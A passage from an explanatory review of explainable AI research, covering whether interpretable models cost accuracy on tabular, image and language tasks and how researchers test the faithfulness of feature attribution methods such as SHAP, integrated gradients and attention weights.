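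Certification works best where somebody eventually learns the right answer. A pathologist can confirm or rule out a tumour that a model predicted, but a court that keeps a man in prison because a model rates him likely to reoffend never finds out what he would have done if released. Certification also needs a defined task. A hospital can collect 1,000 X-rays of collapsed lungs, but there is no comparable sample of everything people might ask a general-purpose chatbot.

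### Methods without a stated purpose

Some researchers who have spent years on explanations make a milder criticism. In *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that the field builds methods before it has settled what they are for or how anyone would know that they work. They think explanations can help, and they don't ask anyone to stop developing methods. The group includes Rudin, who champions interpretable models, and Lakkaraju, who helped show that a misleading explanation can lead people to trust a biased model.

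They give the example of a heat map on a mammogram that correctly highlights a lesion. The map may be faithful, but it is of no use to the radiologist, who had already found the lesion and learns nothing from the map about the diagnosis or what to do next.

To see how common this is, Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 recent papers from three leading machine learning conferences. The questions concerned what each paper claimed to do, and not whether it succeeded. These were among the results:

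| Claim | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Proposes a new method as its main contribution | 77% |
| Tests whether explanations are faithful | 56% |
| Defines explainability or interpretability formally | 11% |
| Includes a user study | 11% |

The researchers checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them. With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. Errors at that rate couldn't account for most of the 77% figure, but a language model that gets one answer in eight wrong could produce much of an 11% figure by mistake. Half the papers in the survey also claimed to be mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, so the results don't describe post-hoc methods in particular.

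In the other survey, 34 researchers and practitioners, most of them academics, answered questions about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc methods. Feature attribution was the most popular choice, used by 24 of them (70.6%), but they named 16 attribution techniques. Eighteen picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, and only ten because rigorous research supported it. Eight (23.5%) had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were. Five of those eight expected the explanations to be correct because they matched what the respondents already believed, which is a test of plausibility.

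Even so, 26 of the 34 said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. This is weak evidence of a benefit. Moshkovitz and colleagues note that people who found explanations useful may have been more inclined to answer, and that earlier research found practitioners enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

Moshkovitz and colleagues disagree with researchers who would let the theory come later, as it did for neural networks. They argue that rising accuracy showed neural networks were improving, while explanation methods have no such signal. They want each paper to state what an explanation is for and who will use it, make claims that an experiment could refute, and test the explanation with those users on that task. They leave open whether validating a model requires explanations at all.

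### Testing the explanations themselves

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count how often researchers do such tests. Working at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, they searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. In 253 of these, the title or abstract contained a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The team read those and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their explanations on people. (MIT Lincoln Laboratory gives the number as 126 on its news page.)

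The 0.7% is almost certainly too low. The search terms leave out "user study", one of the most common names for such a test, and the team didn't read the roughly 18,000 papers that the search excluded. Moshkovitz and colleagues found user studies in 11% of their papers, and an earlier review of 300 conference papers by Nauta and colleagues, which Suh and colleagues cite, put the share at one in five. At leading conferences, the true figure is probably closer to 10% or 20% than to 0.7%, which still leaves most papers without any such test.

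Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were poor. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants only whether they thought a method was explainable, or had them compare its explanation with an obviously worse one.

Suh and colleagues extend the comparison with medicine to explanations. A drug company can't sell a pill just because its biology looks promising, and they see no reason to release an explanation untested just because it is short or in plain English. They want interpretable models tested too. Some of the papers without a test argued that their models were explainable by design and so didn't need one, but a model that its designers can read may still confuse the people who use it.

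### What a trial can miss

A trial tests a model only under the conditions it includes. Suppose the X-ray test included 30 patients with collapsed lungs and an unusual chest shape, and the model caught every case. A model that misses one such case in ten would still catch all 30 about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.04), so the test can't rule out a miss rate close to 10%. Cinà and colleagues add that clinical trials are slow and expensive, often enrol unrepresentative patients, and can quickly become outdated.

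A model can also pass a well-run trial in one place and fail in another. For example, a large hospital might develop a model that identifies patients at risk of a contagious infection and helps staff prevent outbreaks. The same model could perform poorly at a small rural hospital because it was trained on patients at a hospital that restricts antibiotics, and the rural hospital does not restrict them. Feature attributions might not reveal the problem either, because the policy applied to every patient in the training data and so was never an input that could receive a score. A local test before adoption would be more likely to expose it.

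Explanations have a clearer advantage when training and test data share a fault, as with the horse photographs and the pneumonia records. A randomised trial is more likely to reveal such a fault than a test on old records. A large enough trial of the pneumonia model would have shown the danger to asthmatic patients, but some of them might have died after being sent home on the model's advice. Reading the model's rule exposed the danger without putting any patient at risk.

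Cinà and colleagues call the choice between evaluation and explanation a false dichotomy. They want thorough evaluation by default, with explanations helping developers discard implausible models before a trial and decide which patient characteristics to balance between its groups. They argue that how much more explanation a tool needs depends on what it is used for. Software that speeds up the reconstruction of scan images may need none, while a model that predicts complications may need a lot if doctors are supposed to weigh the reasons for its predictions.

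## Does choosing an interpretable model cost accuracy?

Rudin wants the law to forbid black boxes only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Her main factual disagreement with people who prefer to explain black boxes after training is about how often such a model exists. Introductions to the field often answer this question with a chart in which accuracy falls as readability rises. Neural networks are at the accurate end, rule lists and linear models are at the readable end, and all other models are on a line between them.

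Charts that show accuracy falling as interpretability rises are rarely based on measurements. Rudin calls the one in DARPA's call for proposals "fictional". Mumuni and Mumuni present a more recent one as an illustration, and note in the caption that they are assuming complex problems, since simple models do well on simpler ones. Neither chart can be used to estimate how much accuracy an interpretable model would lose on a particular problem.

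The survey *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes an early attempt by Johansson and colleagues to measure the loss of accuracy. They compared random forests with a readable model on 16 classification tasks from drug research. The forests were more accurate, by less than five percentage points on average.

### Why an accurate simple model often exists

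In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman made two claims. The first was that accurate models generally have to be complex. The second was that many quite different models fit the same data about equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Rudin (2025) argues in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that where this effect is strong, accurate models don't have to be complex.

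The Rashomon set contains every model that is nearly as good as the best one:

Rashomon set = all models f for which loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

ε (epsilon) is a tolerance the analyst chooses. If loss is the share of loan records a model gets wrong, the best model gets 20% wrong, and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that gets at most 21% wrong.

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and Ronald Parr argued in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) that a large Rashomon set should contain a simple model. If each model is a point, with similar models close together, a large Rashomon set may contain a whole ball of models, which consists of one complex model and everything within a distance δ (delta) of it. If every complex model also has a simple one within δ, much as a staircase with a few steps can follow a wiggly curve, the ball must contain a simple model.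 That simple model is accurate because the whole ball lies inside the Rashomon set. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four different simple models.

Noise makes the set larger, according to *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023). An outcome is noisy if it varies among cases with identical inputs. For example, if 35% of people with identical records are re-arrested, no model that sees only those records can be right about more than 65% of them. Rudin describes how this leads to simpler models:

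1. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from one sample to another.
2. Complex models therefore do worse on new cases than on the training data.
3. The analyst notices this and switches to a simpler family of models.
4. In the simpler family, a larger fraction of the models are about as good as the best one.

The argument about balls then applies again within that family, so even simpler models may do.

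The same reasoning explains why copying a black box is harder than replacing it. A black box usually gives the same output for the same input, so its outputs contain no noise, and a simple imitation has to reproduce all its quirks. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) concludes that approximating a chosen model generally involves a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. So if a lender's simple rule reproduces only 95 of every 100 of a network's decisions, the lender can't infer that a simple model trained on the repayment records would predict repayment less accurately than the network.

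### What the argument leaves open

The proof holds only if the Rashomon set is large and simple models come close enough to complex ones. Researchers can now list or represent the whole set for some types of model, such as sparse decision trees, but not for large neural networks. The proof also doesn't give a way to find the simple model. Rudin thinks Breiman underrated decision trees because his program, CART, couldn't search for the best tree.

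"Simple" also has a mathematical meaning here. A polynomial of degree five is simpler than one of degree nine, but a judge couldn't understand either one. The loss of accuracy, ε, matters too. For a lender with a million applicants, a loss of one percentage point means 10,000 more mistakes.

In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin and her colleagues find no evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they accept that there is almost always one between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models. Rudin's examples of simple models include additive models and optimised trees that fit on a sheet of paper. A lender who wants a five-line scorecard should expect to lose some accuracy.

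She also limits the claim to noisy problems. Image recognition has little noise, because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair, and she accepts that very complex networks dominate both vision and language. Simple models can still work on some problems with little noise. For example, almost any method does well on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits.

### Tables of data

The best-known test of the claim on a real problem is a contest held in 2018 by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. FICO gave entrants the records of about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit and asked them to train a black box and explain it. Rudin's team instead submitted a readable model that scored groups of related features, such as those about missed payments, and combined the scores. The team reported that the model was about as accurate as the best black boxes they could train on the same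 records. This is good evidence against the organisers' assumption that the task needed a black box, but it comes from one noisy dataset, and the team trained both the readable model and the black boxes.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier research and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, including FICO's records. They trained 16 kinds of model, most with about 200 different settings each. One was the explainable boosting machine, the additive model with one curve per feature and terms for a few pairs of features.

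TabArena ranks models by Elo, the rating system used in chess. A random forest with default settings is rated 1,000, and a model rated 400 points above another should beat it on ten datasets out of eleven. The explainable boosting machine reached 1,292 at its best settings. CatBoost and LightGBM, which add up many decision trees without limiting each tree to one or two features, reached 1,489 and 1,532. The best neural network reached 1,569. CatBoost should therefore beat the explainable boosting machine on about three datasets in four.

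But Elo counts wins and ignores their size. The results for individual datasets are more useful to someone choosing a model:

| Dataset | Measure | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default | AUC (higher is better) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 |
| German credit | AUC | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.835 |
| Airline customer satisfaction | AUC | 0.965 | 0.986 | 0.995 |
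| Strength of concrete | Typical error (lower is better) | 8.15 | 4.37 | 4.21 |
| Noise from an aerofoil | Typical error | 4.74 | 1.94 | 1.33 |

On the two credit datasets and the diabetes data, where nobody can predict the outcome well, the explainable boosting machine is within 0.01 of CatBoost. For German credit and diabetes, that gap is smaller than the variation between test splits, which was about 0.02. CatBoost is clearly better on the airline and aerofoil data, where the inputs largely determine the answer. This fits Rudin's account of noise. The concrete data fit it less well, because the gap is only about 4% even though they are laboratory measurements. Six datasets picked to show the range can't establish a pattern.

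The linear column supports another of her points, that Breiman compared complex models with ones that were too simple. On credit card default, replacing the linear model's straight lines with curves and adding a few pairwise interactions closes nearly all of its accuracy gap with the complex models.

### The newer competitors

Boosted trees are no longer the strongest black boxes for tables. A tabular foundation model is a neural network that has learned from a huge number of tables, many of them artificial. It receives the labelled rows of a new table as part of its input and predicts the missing labels without any further training. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, introduce one and reprint the TabArena leaderboard, which now has 99 entries:

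| Model | Elo | Expected wins against the explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,254 | – |
| CatBoost | 1,400 | 70% |
| TabAbax | 1,676 | 92% |
| Kumo-Tabular | 1,957 | 98% |

These ratings also don't measure the size of the wins. For that, the leaderboard reports how much lower the best model's error on each dataset is than a given model's. The average gap is 20.6% for the explainable boosting machine, 16.7% for CatBoost and 4.4% for Kumo-Tabular. Very roughly, CatBoost's error is 5% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and Kumo-Tabular's is 17% lower. If the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.80 on a yes-or-no outcome, that would mean 0.81 for CatBoost and 0.83 for Kumo-Tabular.

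*TabTune* (2025), a paper about a software library for foundation models, reports that these models are two to four percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. Some of them were trained on real tables, which could include public benchmark data and so inflate their scores. This can't explain the whole gap, because TabAbax was trained only on artificial tables, though its developers reported its score.

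Rudin wrote in 2025 that complex neural networks "haven't made a dent" in many noisy problems. Given the 2026 leaderboard, that is hard to maintain for tabular data in general. It could still hold for the noisiest datasets, because the leaderboard pools them with less noisy ones such as the aerofoil measurements. In line with this, the explainable boosting machine lags further behind CatBoost at predicting quantities (371 points, on only 13 datasets) than at predicting categories (98 points, on 38 datasets), and several of the quantities are physical measurements.

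The leaderboard may slightly overstate the explainable boosting machine's performance. TabArena averages at least eight trained copies of it, as it does for most other models. If it averages probabilities, the combined model is no longer exactly a sum of curves that a person can read.

Another way to narrow the gap is to make the foundation model easier to interpret. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) replaces the last layer so that each prediction is a weighted average of the labels in the training data. A loan officer could see that a predicted default risk of 30% came mostly from ten earlier borrowers, three of whom defaulted. The resulting model, KernelICL, performed on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. However, the weights depend on how similar the borrowers are, and the earlier layers that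 compute this similarity are still a black box.

### Images

Designers of interpretable image models face the same difficulty, since individual pixels mean nothing and a network first has to turn them into something meaningful. A concept bottleneck model works in two stages. A network scores the picture on a list of concepts that people have named, such as "red wings" or "hooked beak". A simple final layer then predicts the bird's species from those scores alone. If the network gets a concept wrong, an expert can correct the score and see the prediction change.

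Pang Wei Koh and colleagues, who named concept bottleneck models in 2020, tested them on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. A bottleneck model misidentified about 20% when its two stages were trained together, and about 24% when its final layer was trained on the true concepts. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were signs of arthritis such as bone spurs, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy.

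The difference between 20% and 24% probably reflects a known fault called leakage. Suppose the network gives "red wings" a score of 0.97 for red-winged birds with long beaks and 0.91 for those with short ones. The final layer can use that gap to tell the species apart, while a reader will believe it used wing colour. Anita Mahinpei and colleagues showed this in 2021 with handwritten digits. A model given only scores for "is a 4" and "is a 5" could tell odd from even among the other digits better than chance. Rounding each score to yes or no removes most of the hidden information, but tends to reduce accuracy.

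Prototype networks need no list of concepts. ProtoPNet, which Rudin's group published in 2019, learns ten typical patches for each bird species from training photographs. It classifies a new picture by comparing it with these patches and adding up the similarities, so it can explain its answer by pointing out that the bird's head looks like a cardinal's head in a training photograph. The group reported that accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points compared with the same networks without prototypes.

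However, the network measures similarity between activations, not between pictures as people see them. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2021 that it can match patches because of almost invisible traces left by image compression. The sum is exact, as in a scoring system, but a person who looks at two matching heads may be wrong about what they have in common. The explanation is then plausible but not faithful, even though it is part of the model's own calculation.

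Medical images can also be far larger than bird photographs, and a single tissue slide can contain billions of pixels. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) accepts that concept and prototype models may be interpretable if people can inspect their parts and trace their behaviour. But most of the networks that classify whole slides are not directly interpretable. The review suggests the more modest aim of having the model output something a pathologist already reasons about, such as a count of dividing cells. The pathologist can check the count on the slide without knowing how the model arrived at it.

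### Language

Concept bottlenecks work fairly well for classifying text. Chung-En Sun and colleagues built language models in 2024 that score a review on named concepts and classify it from the scores. They reported accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers, and sometimes higher. Generating text this way is much harder, because a model that predicts any next word needs far more concepts than one that separates good reviews from bad.

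In February 2026 the start-up Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters that passes its predictions through a layer of concepts. People named about 33,000 of these concepts, and the model learned roughly 100,000 more by itself. The company estimates that the model has about 90% of the capability of comparable models. Somebody still has to work out what the unnamed concepts mean, and any labels for them would be post-hoc explanations, with the same problems as labels for dictionary features.

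In November 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero, up to about 999 in every 1,000, so that each unit connects to only a few others. The researchers could therefore trace complete calculations. For example, one model closes a quotation in computer code by detecting the opening mark, recording whether it was single or double, and copying that type to the end. The part of the network that performed a given task was about one-sixteenth the size of the equivalent part in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

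The researchers estimate that an interpretable model of this kind takes 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. They don't yet know how to make one much larger while keeping it readable. These models are far less capable than current commercial systems.

### The comparisons still missing

For noisy tabular data, such as lenders' and courts' records, the evidence supports Rudin's view more than the chart's trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A well-made additive model is usually almost as accurate as boosted trees, so anyone who wants to use the trees should have to show what the trees add. The case for additive models is weaker against the newest foundation models, and weaker still where the inputs nearly determine the answer. Interpretable image models have lost at most a few percentage points of accuracy under loose design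 constraints and more under strict ones, but these results come mainly from small datasets and older networks. For general-purpose language models, nobody has shown that a fully interpretable model can compete.

A better test on tabular data would use only noisy decisions about people, compare explainable boosting machines and short scorecards with the latest foundation models, and report how many decisions each gets wrong. It should also test them on records from later years and other places. BeyondArena, a newer benchmark of 142 datasets, includes such splits by time and by group, but none of the 41 entries that Cheng and colleagues list for it is an explainable boosting machine.

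Even that would leave out Rudin's strongest claim, that reading a model helps people correct the data and so makes the final system more accurate. To test this, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same flawed records and the same amount of time, restrict one group to readable models, let the other use any model, and score both on cases collected afterwards. For language, they could train readable and ordinary models of several sizes on the same text with the same computing budget, and see whether the gap between them shrinks as the models grow.

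## Do attribution methods describe the model they explain?

For many image and language tasks, no readable model works as well as the best black box, so people often use feature attribution to explain a black box's outputs. LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM always return an answer, but it is hard to check whether that answer is faithful, because nobody knows how the model actually reached its output. Researchers therefore test these methods indirectly, by deleting the features that an attribution ranks highest, retraining the model without them, randomising the model's weights, or planting a known rule.

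### Deleting features

Suppose a model gives a film review a 0.95 probability of being positive, and an attribution highlights "brilliant" and "moving". If the model relied on those words, its confidence should drop without them and hold up when it sees nothing else. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks, turned these expectations into two scores. If s(x) is the probability of the predicted class for the input x, and R is the set of highlighted words, then

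comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

If the probability drops from 0.95 to 0.35 without the two words, and to 0.90 with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should score high on comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low on sufficiency.

The two scores can conflict. If either word alone is enough to produce the model's prediction, an explanation that highlights only "brilliant" scores zero on both, which is perfect for sufficiency and the worst possible score for comprehensiveness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares these scores with a third, infidelity, which measures how well an attribution predicts the effects of many changes to the input. The paper proves that any two of the three can rank the same pair of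 explanations in opposite orders.

Deleting a review's key words may also leave text unlike anything the model saw in training, so its output may change because the text is odd rather than because those words mattered. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effects of changes that the model saw in training. If the test masks words, for example, the model must have trained on text with masked words.

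A researcher who deletes pixels from a photograph has to replace them with something, such as black, noise or a plausible background. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods depends heavily on this choice. For example, integrated gradients with a black baseline gives a black cat a score of zero. A test that paints deleted pixels black can't show that this score is wrong, because painting the cat black doesn't change the image.

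The scores can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) measured comprehensiveness on Evidence Inference, a dataset about medical trials. Words picked by LIME scored 0.16 and words picked at random scored 0.05. The researchers then modified the system without changing its accuracy on whole texts, and the random words scored 0.65. A high score is therefore weak evidence of a good explanation when the people who built the model want a high score.

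### Removing and retraining

Retraining avoids the problem of testing a network on images unlike those it was trained on. In remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, researchers replace the pixels that an attribution ranks highest in every image, then train a new network on the altered images. If the new network is much less accurate, the missing pixels must have contained useful information. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the test, reported five training runs for each method and each share of pixels removed. Many popular methods did no better than picking pixels at random. The methods that did better combined attributions from many noisy copies of an image.

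However, the attribution describes the original network, not the retrained one. A faithful attribution for the classifier that recognised horses by a photographer's tag would highlight the tag, but a network retrained on pictures without tags could learn to recognise the horses themselves and be just as accurate. ROAR would then give the correct attribution a poor score. The paper that introduced ROAR acknowledges that when several features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) adds that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, favour blurry attributions.

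### Randomising the model

A simpler test is whether an explanation depends on the model at all. If a heat map stays the same after someone replaces the network's weights with random numbers, it can't be describing what the network learned.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test on Inception v3, a standard image network, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They randomised Inception v3's layers in 17 stages, from the output back to the input, and computed new heat maps at each stage. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised more than 95% of the training labels but did no better than chance on new images, so a heat map that described what a network had learned should have looked different from one for a network trained on the correct labels.

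Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it computes gradients back through the network, which produces sharp, attractive pictures. Its heat maps hardly changed when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed. Both methods produced pictures much like those from an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained model.

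As the network's weights were randomized, the signs of the integrated gradients scores soon bore no relation to the original ones, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the outline appears in the map even when the gradients are random. Anyone who judged the map by eye could conclude that a network with random weights was relying on the bird.

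Later work partly defends the methods that failed. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images and the task. The researchers made pictures containing two objects and trained networks on labels that depended on only one. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test with eight methods. Every method that left the gradients unmodified during backpropagation responded to the change in weights, including a version of SHAP for neural networks.

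The test is more useful for ruling out methods than for confirming that they work. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless speckles would pass, because changing the weights would change the speckles. For this reason, Adebayo and colleagues call their tests sanity checks to run before using a method.

### Planting a known rule

The pictures with two objects are an example of the fourth kind of test. The researchers had decided which object determined the label, so they knew what a heat map should highlight. *XAI-Units* (2025) collects such tests, pairing datasets with models whose inner workings the researchers know, including models in which features interact or cancel each other out.

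This is the most direct of the four tests, but it has three weaknesses. A method that works on a small model with one simple rule may still fail on a large network. If researchers plant the rule in the training data, the network may learn a different rule that gives the same answers. And even people who know a model's rule exactly can disagree about the right attribution.

### One model with two correct attributions

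Suppose a model has two input features, A and B, which are always equal in the data. Both are 1 half the time and 0 the other half. The model outputs A and ignores B. When both are 1, the output is 1, which is 0.5 above the average output, and SHAP divides that 0.5 between the two features.

When SHAP averages over the unknown features, it can vary them independently of the known ones, or it can keep the correlation between them:

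| Known features | Average output, varied independently | Average output, correlation kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B = 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| A = 1 and B = 1 | 1 | 1 |

If SHAP varies the features independently, A adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second and B adds nothing, so their Shapley values are 0.5 and 0. If SHAP keeps the correlation, learning that B is 1 reveals that A is also 1, so whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.25.

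The first pair of values shows which inputs the model uses, while the second shows which inputs would help someone predict the output. Suppose B is an applicant's race and A is something closely tied to it, such as a postcode. An auditor who wants to know whether the lender's model uses race as an input needs the first pair, because the second would give race a nonzero value even though the model never uses it. But the zero for race in the first pair would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the model's decisions correlate with race.

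Each approach also has a drawback. Varying the features independently means running the model on the case where A is 1 and B is 0, which never occurs. That is harmless here, but a trained network could behave unpredictably on such a case. Keeping the correlation avoids impossible cases, but this model then gets the same attributions, 0.25 and 0.25, as a model that outputs B or one that outputs the average of A and B.

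Correlated features also make attributions unstable when a developer retrains a model. One version may rely on feature A and the next on a correlated feature B, with equal accuracy. A ranking that stays the same for both versions must be wrong about at least one, unless it leaves the order of A and B unspecified. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) extends this argument to prove that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete. The instability comes from the models, so a better attribution method wouldn't remove it.

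### When methods disagree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed, for example about which features mattered most or whether a feature counted for or against the outcome.

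The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets: LIME, SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. These were some of the results:

| Target model | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained to predict COMPAS risk levels from 7 features | Order of all features | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave opposing orders (a negative correlation) for some defendants |
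| News classifier | Top 11 words | Most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the words |
| Image classifier | LIME and SHAP, on patches | Correlation of 0.90 |
| Image classifier | Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, on pixels | Correlation of 0.001 |

Some of this disagreement has an innocent explanation. On the COMPAS data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradients multiplied by the input, but the two groups disagreed with each other. They measure different quantities, as the loan formula shows:

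| Feature | Effect of one more unit (gradient) | Contribution measured from zero (integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.05 | +2.0 |
| Debts | −0.10 | −1.5 |
| Years in job | +0.20 | +0.4 |

The first measure ranks years in the job highest and income lowest, and the second reverses the order. Both rankings are faithful to the formula, because one more year in the job would change the applicant's score more than another thousand in income would, but her income contributed more to the score she received.

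Two methods can therefore disagree without either being wrong, but the disagreement is still a practical problem because users seldom know what each method measures. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. They preferred SHAP in two thirds of the disagreements that involved it.

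*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different attribution methods agree more often. Users then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can both be unfaithful to the model. A developer can even build a model that relies on a feature such as race but whose attributions don't reveal it.

### The dispute over attention weights

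Attention weights seem to remove the need to choose an attribution method, because the network computes them itself. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether these weights show which words were responsible for a prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which carry information from word to word as they process a text.

First, they compared the ranking of words by attention with the ranking by gradients, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset. It was higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in simpler networks that processed each word separately. This is probably because a recurrent network mixes in information from neighbouring words before it computes attention, so a high weight on one word may reflect another word nearby.

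Second, Jain and Wallace looked for different attention weights that would produce the same prediction. One network gave a scathing film review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with most of its attention on "waste". They found weights that focused on "was" and gave the same probability. They concluded that a heat map of the original weights is misleading, because "waste" and "was" couldn't both be responsible.

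Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the first experiment but not the second. They argue that the part of the network that computes attention is trained together with the rest, whereas Jain and Wallace detached it and picked new weights for each review separately, so no single trained network had produced those weights. They also argue that an explanation isn't false just because another one is possible.

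They ran tests of their own. On two news datasets, a network with equal attention on every word did almost as well as one that learned its weights (an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.960 compared with 0.964 on one of them). Changing the weights can't reveal much on a task that hardly needs them. They then trained a simpler network, which saw each word in isolation, to detect diabetes from hospital notes. It used attention weights from different sources:

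| Source of the weights | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simpler network | 0.699 |
| Taken from the recurrent network | 0.753 |
| Taken from a network trained to predict alike but attend differently | 0.503 |

So the original weights were not arbitrary, although for anaemia the alternative weights did just as well. But this experiment shows only that the weights identify words that are useful for the task, not that those words caused a particular prediction. On that narrower question, Jain and Wallace have the better evidence, because the result of their first experiment still holds and both sides accept it. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) concludes that anyone who wants to know which input words mattered should use attribution methods, which were designed for that purpose. Those methods have the problems described above.

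### What an attribution cannot predict

People often use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant may want to know whether a higher income would help, and a developer may want to know whether a watermark affects the output. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, a paper that appeared in the journal *PNAS* in 2024, prove that many attributions can't answer such questions in general. The theorem has three conditions:

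1. The attribution method is complete, so its contributions add up to the change in output from the baseline, and it is linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate curves, one per feature, each feature gets the score that its own curve would give it. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both requirements.
2. The feature can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of change that the user is asking about.
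3. The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways under consideration inside that range, and to follow connected straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of moderate size are.

Now suppose a user applies some rule to the attribution to decide whether a model has a certain behaviour, such as an output that rises with income. Sensitivity is how reliably the rule detects models that have the behaviour, and specificity is how reliably it clears models that don't, both in the worst case. The theorem states that

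specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person who ignored the attribution and said "yes" at random 70% of the time would have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. No rule based only on the attribution is guaranteed to do better than this random guessing.

An example with one feature shows why. Two models both give an approval probability of 0.5 at a baseline income of 50 and 0.7 for an applicant with an income of 60. Completeness therefore requires both to attribute +0.2 to income. But the first model's probability rises steadily from 50, while the second's climbs to 0.9 at an income of 55 and then falls. If the applicant's income rose to 62, her probability would be 0.74 under the first model and 0.62 under the second.

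A positive attribution therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' results.

The theorem covers the worst case, and attributions might work better on networks trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 test cases per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They checked whether attributions predicted which way the output would change and whether it was unusually sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and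 LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets but no better than guessing on images. The image results are weak evidence about heat maps as people use them, because each feature was a single pixel and people look at whole regions.

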